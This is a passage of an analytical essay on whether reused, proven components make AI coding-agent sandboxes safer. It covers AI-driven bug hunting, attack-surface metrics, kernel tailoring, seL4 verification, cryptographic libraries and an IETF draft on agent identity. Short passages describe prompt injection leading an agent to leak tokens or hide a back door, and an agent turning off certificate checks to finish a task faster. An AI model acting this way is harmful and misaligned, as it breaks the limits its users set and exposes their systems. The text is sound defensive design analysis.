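Automated searches for flaws predate language models. A fuzzer feeds a program malformed input until something breaks. By August 2023, Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz had helped people find and fix more than 10,000 flaws in 1,000 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). But a fuzzer mostly detects crashes, and a wrong permission doesn't cause one. A language model can read the source code and reason about what the code should allow.

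In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not then publicly available, so they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic reported that many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's networking code, and another, in the video library FFmpeg, was 16 years old. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*, the OpenBSD flaw was found in a series of about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Judging by its age, the flaw entered the code around 1999, so it was there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and experts didn't find it in the two decades that followed.

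By late May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic said that reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked only 1,752 of these serious ones. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. In an earlier check of 198 findings, contractors had given exactly the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time, so its ratings look less accurate in the larger sample.

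Maintainers have had trouble keeping up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) put the total at 37,966 findings as of November. Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of them, of which 1,654 were duplicates, 419 were withdrawn and only 217 were marked "fixed". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical count by a security vendor, reports that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

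Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and he had confirmed six as low severity. The share that were real vulnerabilities was far below the 90.6% in Anthropic's reviewed sample. Anthropic had by then begun sending unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, and curl may also have fewer serious flaws left than most programs.

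Outsiders can't check much of this. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that developers had patched so few of the flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replied to VulnCheck that the ledger covers only open-source projects. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds and repairs a flaw in its own software, the ledger doesn't include the repair, so 217 understates the total.

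The security company Palo Alto Networks gives even less detail about its own results. Its research group, Unit 42, says its system NOVA found 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. By its own classification, 92% were outside the categories that fuzzers handle well, and many were missing permission checks. Unit 42 has named neither the projects nor the flaws. If the 92% figure is even roughly right, a long history of fuzzing is weak evidence that a component is free of the type of flaw that matters most in a sandbox or a reference monitor.

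### Whether a long record still counts

One reading of these findings is that a good record against human attackers is no longer strong evidence that code is safe. People known for their care had examined the code for twenty-seven years and missed a flaw that a model found at a cost of thousands of dollars. The lifetime calculations leave out hard-to-find flaws, which are the ones that better search tools expose, and attackers will have those tools too.

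Glasswing's findings don't show that old code is no better than new code. Its searches concentrated on important, long-established software, so they were bound to find old flaws. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD shows that the system wasn't free of flaws, but no careful person had claimed it was. Proving that OpenBSD's track record was worthless would require running the same model on comparable new code and finding no more flaws there than in OpenBSD.

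AI could instead make well-known components a better choice than before, because people search them for flaws and repair them first. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports, for example, that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150. A private sandbox gets this attention only if its owner pays for it.

But a search helps users only after somebody repairs the flaws it finds. Between September and November, Anthropic's count of findings rose by nearly 12,000 and its count of fixes by 15. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. When a project is run by a few volunteers, a long list of unrepaired flaws may leave users worse off, because more people know about the flaws. Even a published repair puts users at risk until they install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Unit 42 estimates that organisations take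 55 days on average to install one. An agent's owner who pins an old version of a sandbox for stability misses later repairs, which are the main benefit of the sandbox's popularity.

AI can also review private code. Techzine reports that customers of Claude Security, a commercial scanner based on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, presumably mostly in their own software. A 200-line permission checker is also short enough to search thoroughly many times. A well-known component's advantage therefore depends on whether its maintainers can act on reports quickly, as Mozilla's evidently can. For a builder choosing between two sandboxes, how quickly each project fixed its recent serious flaws is now probably better evidence of its safety than its age.

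### Data that would decide the matter

The most direct test would be to have one model search for flaws in an established sandbox and in several new, private ones with the same functions, using the same budget for each. Reviewers who didn't know which sandbox the code came from would confirm the findings and count serious flaws per thousand lines. If premise 3 is true, the count should be lower for the established sandbox.

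Repeated searches of one component would show whether its flaws are running out. If one model searches three times with the same budget, developers fix everything it finds each time, and the confirmed findings fall from 80 to 20 to 5, the model is running out of flaws it can find. The overlap between two searches of unrepaired code also gives an estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. If one search finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the searches have found 80, so about 20 are left. This assumes that the searches are independent, but two runs of one model will tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate of the remaining flaws too low.

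The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose sharply between September and November, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This may be an early sign that searches have begun to overlap, but it could equally result from a change in how Anthropic keeps the ledger.

Code can still contain flaws after one model stops finding them, and the next model may find more. The 271 flaws found in Firefox 150 were more than ten times the number that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 148. Alexopoulos and colleagues had expected modern fuzzers to produce a surge in discoveries of old flaws, then a decline as the backlog ran out. They saw neither in Linux, and one explanation they offer is that new fuzzing techniques kept arriving and turning up very old flaws. Four of the five longest-lived flaws in their hand-checked data were in Linux and had lasted about 13 years, and fuzzers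 found two of those in a part of the system that people had already fuzzed. Having survived several models will be a strong record if each new model finds fewer serious flaws in Firefox than the last, but if each finds many more, a clean result will be reliable only until the next model comes out.

Knowing the age of the flawed lines would help explain why old code looked cleaner. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flawed code was younger on average than the code around it, and that in Chromium the gap was widening. They took this as a sign that the oldest parts were maturing, and doubted the other explanation, that people had stopped looking there. A model that searches every file with equal effort can test this. If its confirmed findings are also mostly in young code, older code does have fewer flaws. If they are spread evenly over old and young lines, the earlier results reflected where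 people had looked.

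## Measuring attack surface and trusted code

Premise 4 is that reducing the amount of trusted code and the number of interfaces leads to fewer flaws and makes review easier. There is strong evidence that small programs take less work to check thoroughly. There is also good reason to think that a flaw does less damage when the code containing it has few privileges. It is less clear how quickly the number of flaws falls as code shrinks, so a small new component isn't automatically better than a large old one.

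### Scoring the ways into a system

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack instead of bugs. They picked twenty features of Windows that attackers had often used, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. They weighted each feature by their own expert judgement and added up the weights for seven versions of Windows. Windows Server 2003 scored lowest, which fitted how the versions had fared against the worms of the time.

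Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, tried the same method on Linux but found no systematic way to choose the weights. They replaced the expert's list with a procedure:

1. Find the program's entry points and exit points. An entry point is a method (a callable piece of the program) that receives data from outside. This happens when a user or another program calls it, when it reads stored data, or when it calls another program and gets a result back. An exit point sends data out.
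2. List the channels, such as network sockets, through which outsiders can connect.
3. List the stored data, such as files, that an attacker can use to pass data in or get data out.
4. For each method, channel and data item, estimate the damage an attacker could do with it and divide by the effort of using it.
5. Add up the ratios separately for methods, channels and data, which gives three totals.

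Suppose a helper program for a coding agent has two methods. One runs with administrator rights, and any program on the machine can call it. The other runs with ordinary rights and requires a password. If the administrator method has invented scores of 5 for damage and 1 for effort, its damage-to-effort ratio is 5. If the password-protected method has invented scores of 2 and 4, its ratio is 0.5. Removing the administrator method would then cut the total for methods by 91%.

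Counting stored data as part of the attack surface is useful for agents. In Claude Code, a settings file let a repository run commands before the user had agreed to anything. That file had a very high damage-to-effort ratio because anyone who could write to the repository could write the file, and the command ran with the user's permissions.

The totals don't measure code quality. Manadhata and Wing stress that the size of a program's attack surface doesn't determine how many vulnerabilities it has. They also compare only similar systems, such as two file-transfer servers, and even then one system can be higher on one of the three totals and lower on another. Heumann, Keller and Tuerpe (2010) thought the definition was slightly tailored to computers that offer network services. For an agent, file permissions show how hard it is to plant a text but not how hard it is to mislead the model with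 it.

The method would also have missed the danger of the approved domain in Claude Cowork, because it counts the connection to that domain as a single channel.

### Removing kernel code that nobody uses

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so every program on the machine depends on it. Companies that distribute Linux don't know what their customers will do with it, so they switch on as many features as they can. *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that works out which features one machine needs and produces a kernel without most of the rest. The tool records which kernel functions run during a typical workload and traces them back to lines of source code. A logic solver then finds a configuration that includes those lines. For a web server, about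 ten minutes of recording was enough to find nearly everything it needed, although the researchers had to add eight options that the recorder couldn't detect.

The measurement starts from the functions that an attacker can call directly and follows every further call, stopping at functions that check for privileges the attacker lacks. All the functions reached make up the attack surface. The measurement has two versions, one for an attacker who can reach the whole running kernel and one for an attacker who controls only an unprivileged program, perhaps inside a sandbox. The unprivileged attacker is the better model of a misled coding agent.

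| Web server | Standard kernel | Tailored kernel | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, whole kernel | 6,080,858 | 895,513 | 85% |
| Lines an unprivileged program can reach | 2,403,022 | 425,361 | 82% |
| Functions with a past security fix, whole kernel | 848 | 338 | 60% |
| Functions with a past security fix that an unprivileged program can reach | 485 | 203 | 58% |

A workstation that shared files over a network gave similar results. Across both machines and all the measures, the reductions ranged from roughly 50% to 85%, and neither machine became noticeably slower.

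Tailoring the web server's kernel removed a smaller share of its known flaws than of its lines of code. Of the 34,880 functions kept, 338 (about 1%) had needed a security fix, compared with 510 of the 196,036 removed (about 0.26%). Kurmus and colleagues write that the kept functions had fewer recorded flaws on average than the removed ones, but their counts show the opposite.

The difference may only reflect where people looked. Kurmus and colleagues suspect that reviewers search heavily used code harder and that rarely used code still has many flaws that are easy to find. One such flaw let ordinary users take control of the machine through RDS, an obscure type of network socket. The tailored workstation kernel didn't include RDS. *A Reliable and Practical Approach to Kernel Attack Surface Reduction* (2018) gives another example, a flaw in a performance-monitoring function that a web server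 never calls.

Tailoring partly reconciles the two parts of the design rule, using proven components and keeping designs small. The tool changes only the configuration, so the builder gets a smaller kernel while keeping source code that many people have reviewed. But few other people run that exact configuration, and Kurmus and colleagues concede that it could expose previously unseen bugs.

Even in the tailored kernel, an unprivileged program can reach 425,361 lines of code, more than there were in the operating system that Anderson judged far too large to analyse completely. The method also works best for a machine with a fixed job. A coding agent that writes new commands every day may need a kernel feature that it didn't use during the recording.

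### What a microkernel would have prevented

A designer can move features out of the trusted part instead of deleting them. A microkernel keeps only basic functions, such as controlling access to memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers, file systems and network software run as separate programs, each with only the permissions it needs.

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, estimated what this design would have done about Linux's worst flaws. They took all 115 published Linux flaws that had a severity score of at least 9 out of 10 as of late 2017. They then imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions built on seL4, and a flawless application running on it that needed the network, stored files and the display. For each flaw, two of the authors independently judged how far an attacker could still harm that application, and the third settled disagreements.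 Three flaws came with too little information to judge. The other 112 divided as follows:

- 33 (29%) would not have harmed the application on any microkernel.
- 12 (11%) could also occur in a microkernel, but not in one with a proof of correctness.
- 19 (17%) would only have let the attacker shut down one service.
- 43 (38%) would still have let the attacker read or alter data.
- 5 (4%) would have been as serious as before.

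One of the 33 was in a driver for wireless USB devices. The driver mishandled a negative number, so an attacker could send a crafted packet and overwrite kernel memory. On a microkernel, the driver would have been a separate program that could communicate with the Wi-Fi software and little else. One of the five was in a touchscreen driver with access to the chip's unsigned start-up software. An attacker could replace that software and take control before any kernel started.

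Biggs and colleagues emphasise that 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical. That figure is generous because it includes 43 flaws that would still have exposed or altered data. If an agent's credentials are in a file, an attacker who controls only the file system already has them. For an agent's owner, the more useful figure is 57%, the share of flaws that would have done nothing worse than stop a service.

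The authors also rated the flaws themselves, and one of them, Heiser, is a creator of seL4. The paper doesn't report how often the two raters disagreed. It gives a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points, which is probably too small because some of the flaws don't seem to be independent. Twelve of them have almost consecutive catalogue numbers and the same rating, which suggests that they are closely related. The authors assumed that the application protects itself where it can, for example by encrypting what it sends, but acknowledged that most existing applications don't do this fully.

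The study's results are about the damage flaws can do, and they support least privilege at least as much as smallness. They don't show that a microkernel system would have fewer flaws. An operating system with all of Linux's functions would still need a great deal of code for drivers and file systems, and the study doesn't estimate how many new flaws that code would contain.

### The seL4 proof

Small size has a clearer benefit when people want to prove that code is correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly at the time of the original proof. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was itself 200,000 lines long. People wrote it by hand, and a computer checked every step.

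After proving that the C code meets its specification, researchers proved that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability, and that the compiled program matches the C code. Because of this last proof, users don't have to trust the compiler, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long.

*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) puts the first proof at 11 person-years, excluding reusable tools. Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 person-years for design, documentation, code and proof together. In *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a post on the blog microkerneldude, Heiser estimated that the work cost two to three times as much as developing a similar system with ordinary quality assurance. By 2026 he was comparing it with other high-assurance software instead, and found that it cost no more.

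The cost rises steeply with size. Heiser reports that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the size of the specification. If specifications grow in step with code, and 8,500 lines took 11 person-years, then the 425,361 lines within reach in the tailored Linux kernel, about 50 times as many, would take

11 × 50² = 27,500 person-years

A 2,000-line component would take about seven person-months. The exact figures are unreliable because they are extrapolated from a single project. Dividing Linux into 50 separate modules might reduce the total to 550 person-years, but Heiser warns that such savings are highly optimistic because the separate specifications would be longer in total than a single one.

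The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the proof assumes the hardware, the assembly code and the management of the processor's caches are correct, and that it omits about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The project relies on careful manual review for these parts and accepts that they may contain faults. According to Heiser, the proof currently applies only to a single processor core and doesn't rule out timing leaks, in which one program can obtain another's secrets from how long operations take. He expects researchers to finish verifying a version with stricter control of processor time in 2027.

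A verified kernel is still part of the trusted computing base in the usual sense of the term, although Heiser concludes that verification removes it. The proof gives people a much better reason to rely on the kernel.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* that they kept the proof up to date through almost a decade of code changes. This takes continuing work, and the proofs now run to well over a million lines for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

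Small size without a proof offers less. Heiser notes that three commercial microkernel systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have had critical vulnerabilities.

### Setting size against density

The following calculation uses invented numbers to compare a large, well-known component with a small new one. A reused service has 200,000 lines and 0.05 unknown flaws per thousand lines. A new component with the same function has 2,000 lines and 1 unknown flaw per thousand. The expected number of flaws is size times density:

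reused service: 200 × 0.05 = 10

new component: 2 × 1 = 2

The new component has fewer flaws, despite having twenty times as many per line, because it is a hundredth of the size. It would no longer have fewer if its density rose to 5 flaws per thousand lines, or if it grew to 10,000 lines at the same density. In general, the smaller component has fewer flaws if the ratio of sizes exceeds the ratio of flaw densities. Google estimates that five years of ageing lowers the flaw density of code by a factor of 3.4 to 7.4, which would not offset a hundredfold difference in size.

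The new component could reach the break-even density of 5. Biggs and colleagues cite an estimate by Hatton that software averages 6 faults of all kinds per thousand lines, with 0.5 to 1 in the best cases. At the average rate, the new component would have 12 faults. In most programs only a few of these would affect security, but in a permission checker a large share might.

An attacker can exploit only the flaws they can reach. Suppose the agent can reach all of the new component but only part of the reused service. Kurmus and colleagues' web server gives realistic figures for how large that part might be. An unprivileged program can reach about 40% of the lines in the standard kernel, and about 7% of that original total after the kernel is tailored.

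| What counts | Reused service | New component |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 10 | 2 |
| Flaws in reach, if 40% of the service's lines are | 4 | 2 |
| Flaws in reach, if 7% of the service's lines are | 0.7 | 2 |
| Flaws in reach, if 24% of the service's flaws are | 2.4 | 2 |

With 7% of its lines in reach, the reused service is the better choice, and it remains so until 20% of its lines are in reach. This assumes flaws are spread evenly over the code. In the kernel study, the 7% of lines still in reach after tailoring contained 24% of the functions with a past security fix. If unknown flaws follow the same pattern, the service has 2.4 flaws in reach and the two options are nearly equal. If they are concentrated in rarely used code, as Kurmus and colleagues suspect, the service is clearly better.

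Severity can reverse the answer again. Suppose a flaw in the new component lets the agent do anything, while a flaw in the reused service exposes only one function and does a tenth of the damage. Counting all flaws, the expected damage is 2 × 10 = 20 for the new component and 10 × 1 = 10 for the service, so the service is safer. The two would be equally safe if a flaw in the new component did five times as much damage as one in the service. If instead the service runs with administrator rights and the new component can touch only one repository, the expected damage becomes 100 for the service and 2 for the new component. A builder can often change these privileges more easily than the size of the code.

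A component also has to be smaller than its expected number of flaws suggests, because an attacker needs only one. If flaws occur independently, a component with N expected flaws has an e^(−N) chance of having none. That chance is practically zero for the service, with its 10 expected flaws, and 14% for the new component, with its 2. Going from 10 expected flaws to 2 therefore gives a determined attacker more work but probably still leaves a flaw to find. A 200-line permission checker of the same quality would have 0.2 expected flaws and an 82% chance of having none.

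### Objections to counting code

Many engineers consider lines of code a poor measure of security, and Kurmus and colleagues partly agree, since the size of the Linux kernel varies by up to a factor of ten with its configuration. They also measured the web server's kernel by cyclomatic complexity, which reflects the number of separate paths through a function. By that measure the kernel shrank by 84%, almost the same as by lines of code. It shrank by 63% when they also weighted each function's complexity by its position in the call graph. Every measure showed an improvement, though the size varied. These results compare two versions of the same program, so they give little support to using line counts to compare the security of an old sandbox in C with that of a new one in Rust. In that comparison, a line count mainly indicates how much work a thorough review would take.

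Another objection is that complexity removed from one place may reappear in another. seL4 has no file system, networking or device drivers, so somebody has to add them. Designing for a single purpose removes some of the complexity. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 at Heiser's university, has an Ethernet driver of 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same hardware. If LionsOS lacks a driver for a device, users can run a Linux driver inside a virtual machine, but that driver depends on a large amount of Linux code. Heiser advises against doing this for safety-critical devices.

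A team that picks a minimal sandbox for its agent may face the same problem. If the sandbox doesn't filter network traffic, the team has to write firewall rules and start-up scripts. These are integration code, the code and configuration that join reused components. Integration code belongs to the trusted computing base even though it isn't in the sandbox's line count, so a fair comparison includes it for both systems.

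A system may also be smaller because it has lost a protection, as the Therac-25 lost the Therac-20's interlocks. Kurmus and colleagues acknowledge that extra code can reduce the attack surface, for example by cleaning up input before other functions receive it. Their method could remove such code by accident. Their recording for the web server's kernel ended before they ran a security scan on the machine, so the tool could have left out a defence that runs only during an attack. The scan found no significant difference between the two kernels, but it tested web applications, not the kernel's own defences. An administrator can force the tool to keep chosen features. Anyone trimming a kernel for an agent should first list the isolation and logging features that the sandbox depends on, and use this option to keep them.

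## Reusing cryptography and identity standards

The case for reuse in an agent's tooling is strongest for cryptography. A coding agent depends on cryptography when connecting to a repository, proving its identity or checking a package's signature. In *Doing Crypto* (2014), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin repeats what he calls the oldest advice on the subject, which is never to invent your own primitives (basic building blocks such as ciphers) or protocols.

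### Why private cryptography is a bad bet

Cryptographers define exactly what a cipher has to achieve. In a common definition of secure encryption, an attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them picked at random, and guesses which one it was. The attacker may also request encryptions of any other messages. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

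Pr[correct guess] ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is too small to matter in practice. This definition removes much of the difficulty with premise 2, that a record in one setting is evidence about another. Unlike a sandbox's record of ordinary use, it already allows for an attacker who chooses the inputs, so years of failed attempts by experts are evidence about the situation a builder cares about. The AES cipher is also the same mathematical function on a laptop as in a data centre.

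The best-known algorithms are public as well, so anyone can attack them and publish the result. Their security depends only on the key, and an owner can replace a leaked key far more easily than a leaked design.

The third reason is that the builder can't see a failure. A weak cipher still turns messages into apparent nonsense and back again. *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from crypt_blowfish, a library that scrambles passwords for storage. The code packed several characters of a password into one number, but it treated any character with a code of 128 or more, such as an accented letter, as negative. Adding such a character overwrote up to three earlier characters with 1 bits, so they no longer affected the result. Users could still log in, because the program made the same mistake every time. The library also passed its tests,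 which included no such characters. Other programmers had made this error in 1996, and it turned up in another library in 2012.

Steinbach, Großschädl and Rønne describe mistakes in carrying digits between parts of very large numbers. These mistakes appear only for extremely rare inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find them, but they may let an attacker forge signatures or recover secret keys.

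The MIFARE Classic, a contactless card for public transport and building access, shows the risk of relying on a private design. Its maker kept the cipher secret from the mid-1990s. Around 2008, researchers reconstructed it, partly by examining the chip under a microscope, and soon found ways to recover keys and copy cards with cheap equipment. Even without those weaknesses, the keys were only 48 bits long, so a machine testing a billion a second could have tried them all in about 78 hours. Secrecy delayed the attack, but it also kept away the people who would have pointed out the faults before operators had issued huge numbers of cards. Without that scrutiny, more than ten years without a public break was very weak evidence of security.

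### Mistakes in using a sound library

Lazar and colleagues studied where cryptographic mistakes occur when programmers have sound algorithms available. They took 337 publicly catalogued flaws labeled "Cryptographic Issues" from January 2011 to May 2014, and excluded 68 that didn't break the cryptography or came with too little information. Of the remaining 269, 46 (17%) were in cryptographic libraries and 223 (83%) were in applications.

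The 83% figure overstates how often programmers misuse libraries. In 79 of the application flaws, the program sent, stored or logged sensitive data without encrypting it at all. Without those cases, applications account for 144 of 190 flaws, or 76%. The most common mistakes were:

- inadequate checks on the certificates that identify servers (42)
- weak or obsolete ciphers (35)
- secret keys written into the program itself (25)
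- errors in the logic of authentication (22)
- predictable starting values for random-number generators (16)

These figures count flaws and don't show how many people each one affected. A mistake in an application usually affects only that application, while one in a library affects everything built on it. A flaw in how the GnuTLS library checked certificates lasted more than ten years and affected hundreds of software packages. Apple's library had a similar flaw for over a year because one duplicated line made it skip the last part of a signature check.

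Programmers can also go wrong by accepting a library's default settings. Lazar and colleagues cite a finding that 65% of Android applications using cryptography encrypted data with AES in its default mode, ECB. The weakness is in ECB rather than AES itself, because ECB encrypts each block of a message separately, so two identical blocks give identical results. An attacker playing the guessing game above could guess right every time by submitting one message with two identical blocks and another with two different ones.

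A small interface may help an ordinary application more than a small library would. Lazar and colleagues recommend designs like Keyczar, a library with one function to encrypt and one to decrypt. Keyczar chooses the cipher and its settings, adds protection against tampering, and keeps keys out of the program's code.

Agents make the certificate problem harder. A coding agent that hits a certificate error may turn off certificate checking to finish its task faster, as many programmers have done. If a proxy outside the sandbox makes the external connection and checks the certificate, commands inside the sandbox can't disable that check.

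### Flaws inside the libraries

*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) studied 312 flaws published from 2010 to 2020 in eight open-source cryptographic libraries written in C or C++. Almost half were in OpenSSL. Only 27.2% of the flaws with a recorded type were cryptographic, while 37.2% were errors in managing memory or other resources. Of the 99 flaws rated most severe by a newer scoring system, only 11 were cryptographic.

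Lazar and colleagues left out Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that became public in April 2014, because it wasn't a cryptographic mistake. The code failed to check a length, so anyone who could connect to an affected server could read parts of its private memory. Because the study excluded this flaw, its 17% also understates how much can go wrong in a library.

The group's later results differ somewhat. *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024) attributes 27.5% of flaws across all the libraries studied to cryptographic design and implementation, and a further 19.4% to side channels, such as leaks through the time a calculation takes. Avoiding side channels also takes cryptographic expertise, so nearly half of the flaws were of kinds that a general programmer would struggle to recognise. In the libraries written in C and C++, memory errors caused or worsened 48.4% of flaws.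 A memory-safe language would prevent most of those but wouldn't help much with the rest.

In their 2021 study, Blessing and colleagues also tested whether more code brings more flaws. Across four OpenSSL releases, developers introduced between 0.8 and 1.8 known flaws per thousand lines of net new code. Blessing and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.8 between the size of a release and its number of flaws, but ranking their published figures gives only 0.4. With four releases, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.4 more than a third of the time, so this comparison is weak evidence for premise 4.

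Better evidence comes from LibreSSL and BoringSSL. After Heartbleed, OpenBSD's developers made LibreSSL by copying OpenSSL and removing code, and Google made BoringSSL the same way for its own use. When they copied it, OpenSSL already contained 59 flaws that were discovered only after both libraries were released. The researchers checked how many of these flaws the cuts had removed.

| Library | Code removed | Later-discovered flaws removed |
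|---|---|---|
| LibreSSL | 22% | 15 of 59 (25%) |
| BoringSSL | 70% | 24 of 59 (41%) |

Deleting code clearly removed flaws, and each project kept code that many people had used and reviewed. But the effect wasn't proportional, as Blessing and colleagues claim. The code that BoringSSL kept had about three times as many of these flaws per line as the code it deleted. The tailored Linux kernels showed the same pattern. In both cases, the reason may be that people look for flaws in the code they use. The reduction in size also didn't last, and by 2020 LibreSSL had grown back to about the size of OpenSSL at the time of Heartbleed.

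Neither study compares established libraries with private ones, so the title *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* goes further than the data. Given the flaw rates, a tiny private library might have fewer memory errors than OpenSSL. But its author would have to avoid cryptographic and side-channel errors without outside reviewers, and nobody would warn them about any they made.

A sound cryptographic algorithm can still be implemented badly in a library or used incorrectly. Most agents also need to use the high-level functions of an up-to-date library, keep certificate checks on, and have a dedicated key store create and hold their keys.

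### An identity for the agent

Agents also have to prove who is making a request (authentication) and that they are allowed to make it (authorization). In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues propose to do this almost entirely with existing standards. They published the proposal in March 2026 as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and revised it in July. By September the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) had adopted it and replaced it with its own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group will work on the text, which isn't yet a standard.

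Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program that needs an identity of its own. In the July version they combine these parts:

- **Identifier.** Each agent has exactly one WIMSE identifier, a structured name that stays the same for the life of the identity. It can be a SPIFFE identifier, from an existing system that many organisations use to identify their programs.
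- **Credential.** The agent proves that it owns the name with a cryptographic key and a certificate or token that should expire soon.
- **Mutual TLS.** TLS is the protocol that protects most web connections. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client presents one too.
- **OAuth.** This widely used framework lets a user grant a program limited access to a service without giving it the user's password. The program receives an access token that names the agent, the user, the intended service and the permitted operations.

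They reject static API keys, the long strings that many services issue to identify a customer's software. Anyone who copies a key can use it, it doesn't prove which program is calling, and it often stays valid for months or years. If an owner replaces a key every 90 days, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. With a one-hour token, the average is 30 minutes. The shorter lifetime helps a lot against someone who finds an old log file, but if a misled agent sends a token out, an attacker can use it within seconds.

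For this reason the draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credentials. The model requests an action, and ordinary software adds the credential afterwards, so prompt injection can't make the model reveal a secret it never had. In a coding agent, leaving the secret out of the prompt isn't enough, because the model can request a command that prints a file or an environment variable. The sandbox must also hide the credentials from those commands, for example by keeping the credentials in a program outside the sandbox.

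### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks the coding agent to fix a failing test and propose the change for review. The agent reaches the repository through a hosted tool, and all the services support the draft.

1. The organisation's identity system checks which software is starting and where it is running. It then issues a certificate that is valid for one hour and contains the agent's identifier. The agent program holds the matching private key outside the sandbox.
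2. The agent program sends the developer's browser to the authorization server. The developer signs in and agrees to let the agent propose changes to one repository.
3. The authorization server returns a short code through the browser. The agent program exchanges it for an access token, using its certificate to prove that it is the right client.
4. The model writes the repair and produces text that asks for the tool "propose change", with the repository's name and the new code. This text contains no credentials.
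5. The agent program opens a mutual TLS connection to the tool and attaches the access token to the request.
6. The tool checks the certificate and the token. It refuses the request if the token has expired, was meant for another service or doesn't cover this operation.
7. The tool exchanges the token for a new one meant for the repository service. Kasselman and colleagues warn against passing on the original, since every service that receives a token is another place where someone can steal it.
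8. The services record the agent, the user, the action and the decision in tamper-evident logs, and the result goes back to the model.

If instructions in a malicious file lead the model to try to change a different repository, the request fails at step 6. But every check succeeds if the instructions lead it to hide a back door in the repair, because the agent's identity is valid and the developer allowed it to propose changes.

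Proxies complicate step 5. A proxy that inspects traffic has to end the agent's TLS connection and open another, so the tool no longer receives the agent's certificate. The draft has the agent sign the request itself, so that the signature passes through the proxy. Someone who captures the signed request might send it again, so the receiver also has to check the request's expiry time, its intended recipient and whether the request has been received before.

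The draft is also stricter about approval than many current agents. It requires approval to lead to a grant from the authorization server, so a click in the agent's own window isn't enough. This gives auditors a record that the agent can't invent, but it doesn't make users read the prompts more carefully.

### What the draft leaves open

Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its mission and note that people usually express it in ordinary language. Someone or something has to turn the mission into a list of permissions before the agent asks for a token, but their draft does not cover this step. It also leaves the policy format to each organisation.

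In the example, "repair the failing test" might require reading one repository, installing packages and proposing a change. It might also require access to a test database that the developer didn't mention. As with a sandbox, the developer will soon notice a grant that is too narrow but may never notice one that is too broad. No proven component exists for deriving policies from natural language, and OAuth will enforce a permission even if it was badly chosen.

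Even a well-chosen permission may be too coarse. A token that lets an agent propose changes to one repository doesn't limit what those changes contain. In the first three days of September 2026, subscribers to the WIMSE mailing list exchanged 14 messages about how to bind an OAuth authorization to the specific arguments of a tool call, according to the IETF archive (2026).

Another criticism concerns size. The minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), a June meeting, record Pieter Kasselman making the case for the draft by saying that AI is software, that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols for it, and that they aren't starting from scratch. Yaron Sheffer supported the work but thought the draft felt "more like shopping list of standards". He asked whether the WIMSE parts could work alone or needed OAuth, and how the two would fit together. His question is about integration code,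 because even if each standard is sound, every organisation still has to connect identifiers, certificates, tokens and revocation notices correctly.

Some of these standards are also better tested than others. OAuth has been widely used for years and has a body of published attacks and fixes. SPIFFE has real deployments, but several WIMSE specifications were still drafts when the IETF working group reviewed them in the summer of 2026. Public services also lag behind the standards. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues web interfaces, found only 13 providers that declared support for mutual TLS when it scanned its catalogue in August. An agent that uses other services may have to exchange its identity for whatever credential they accept, possibly a static key.

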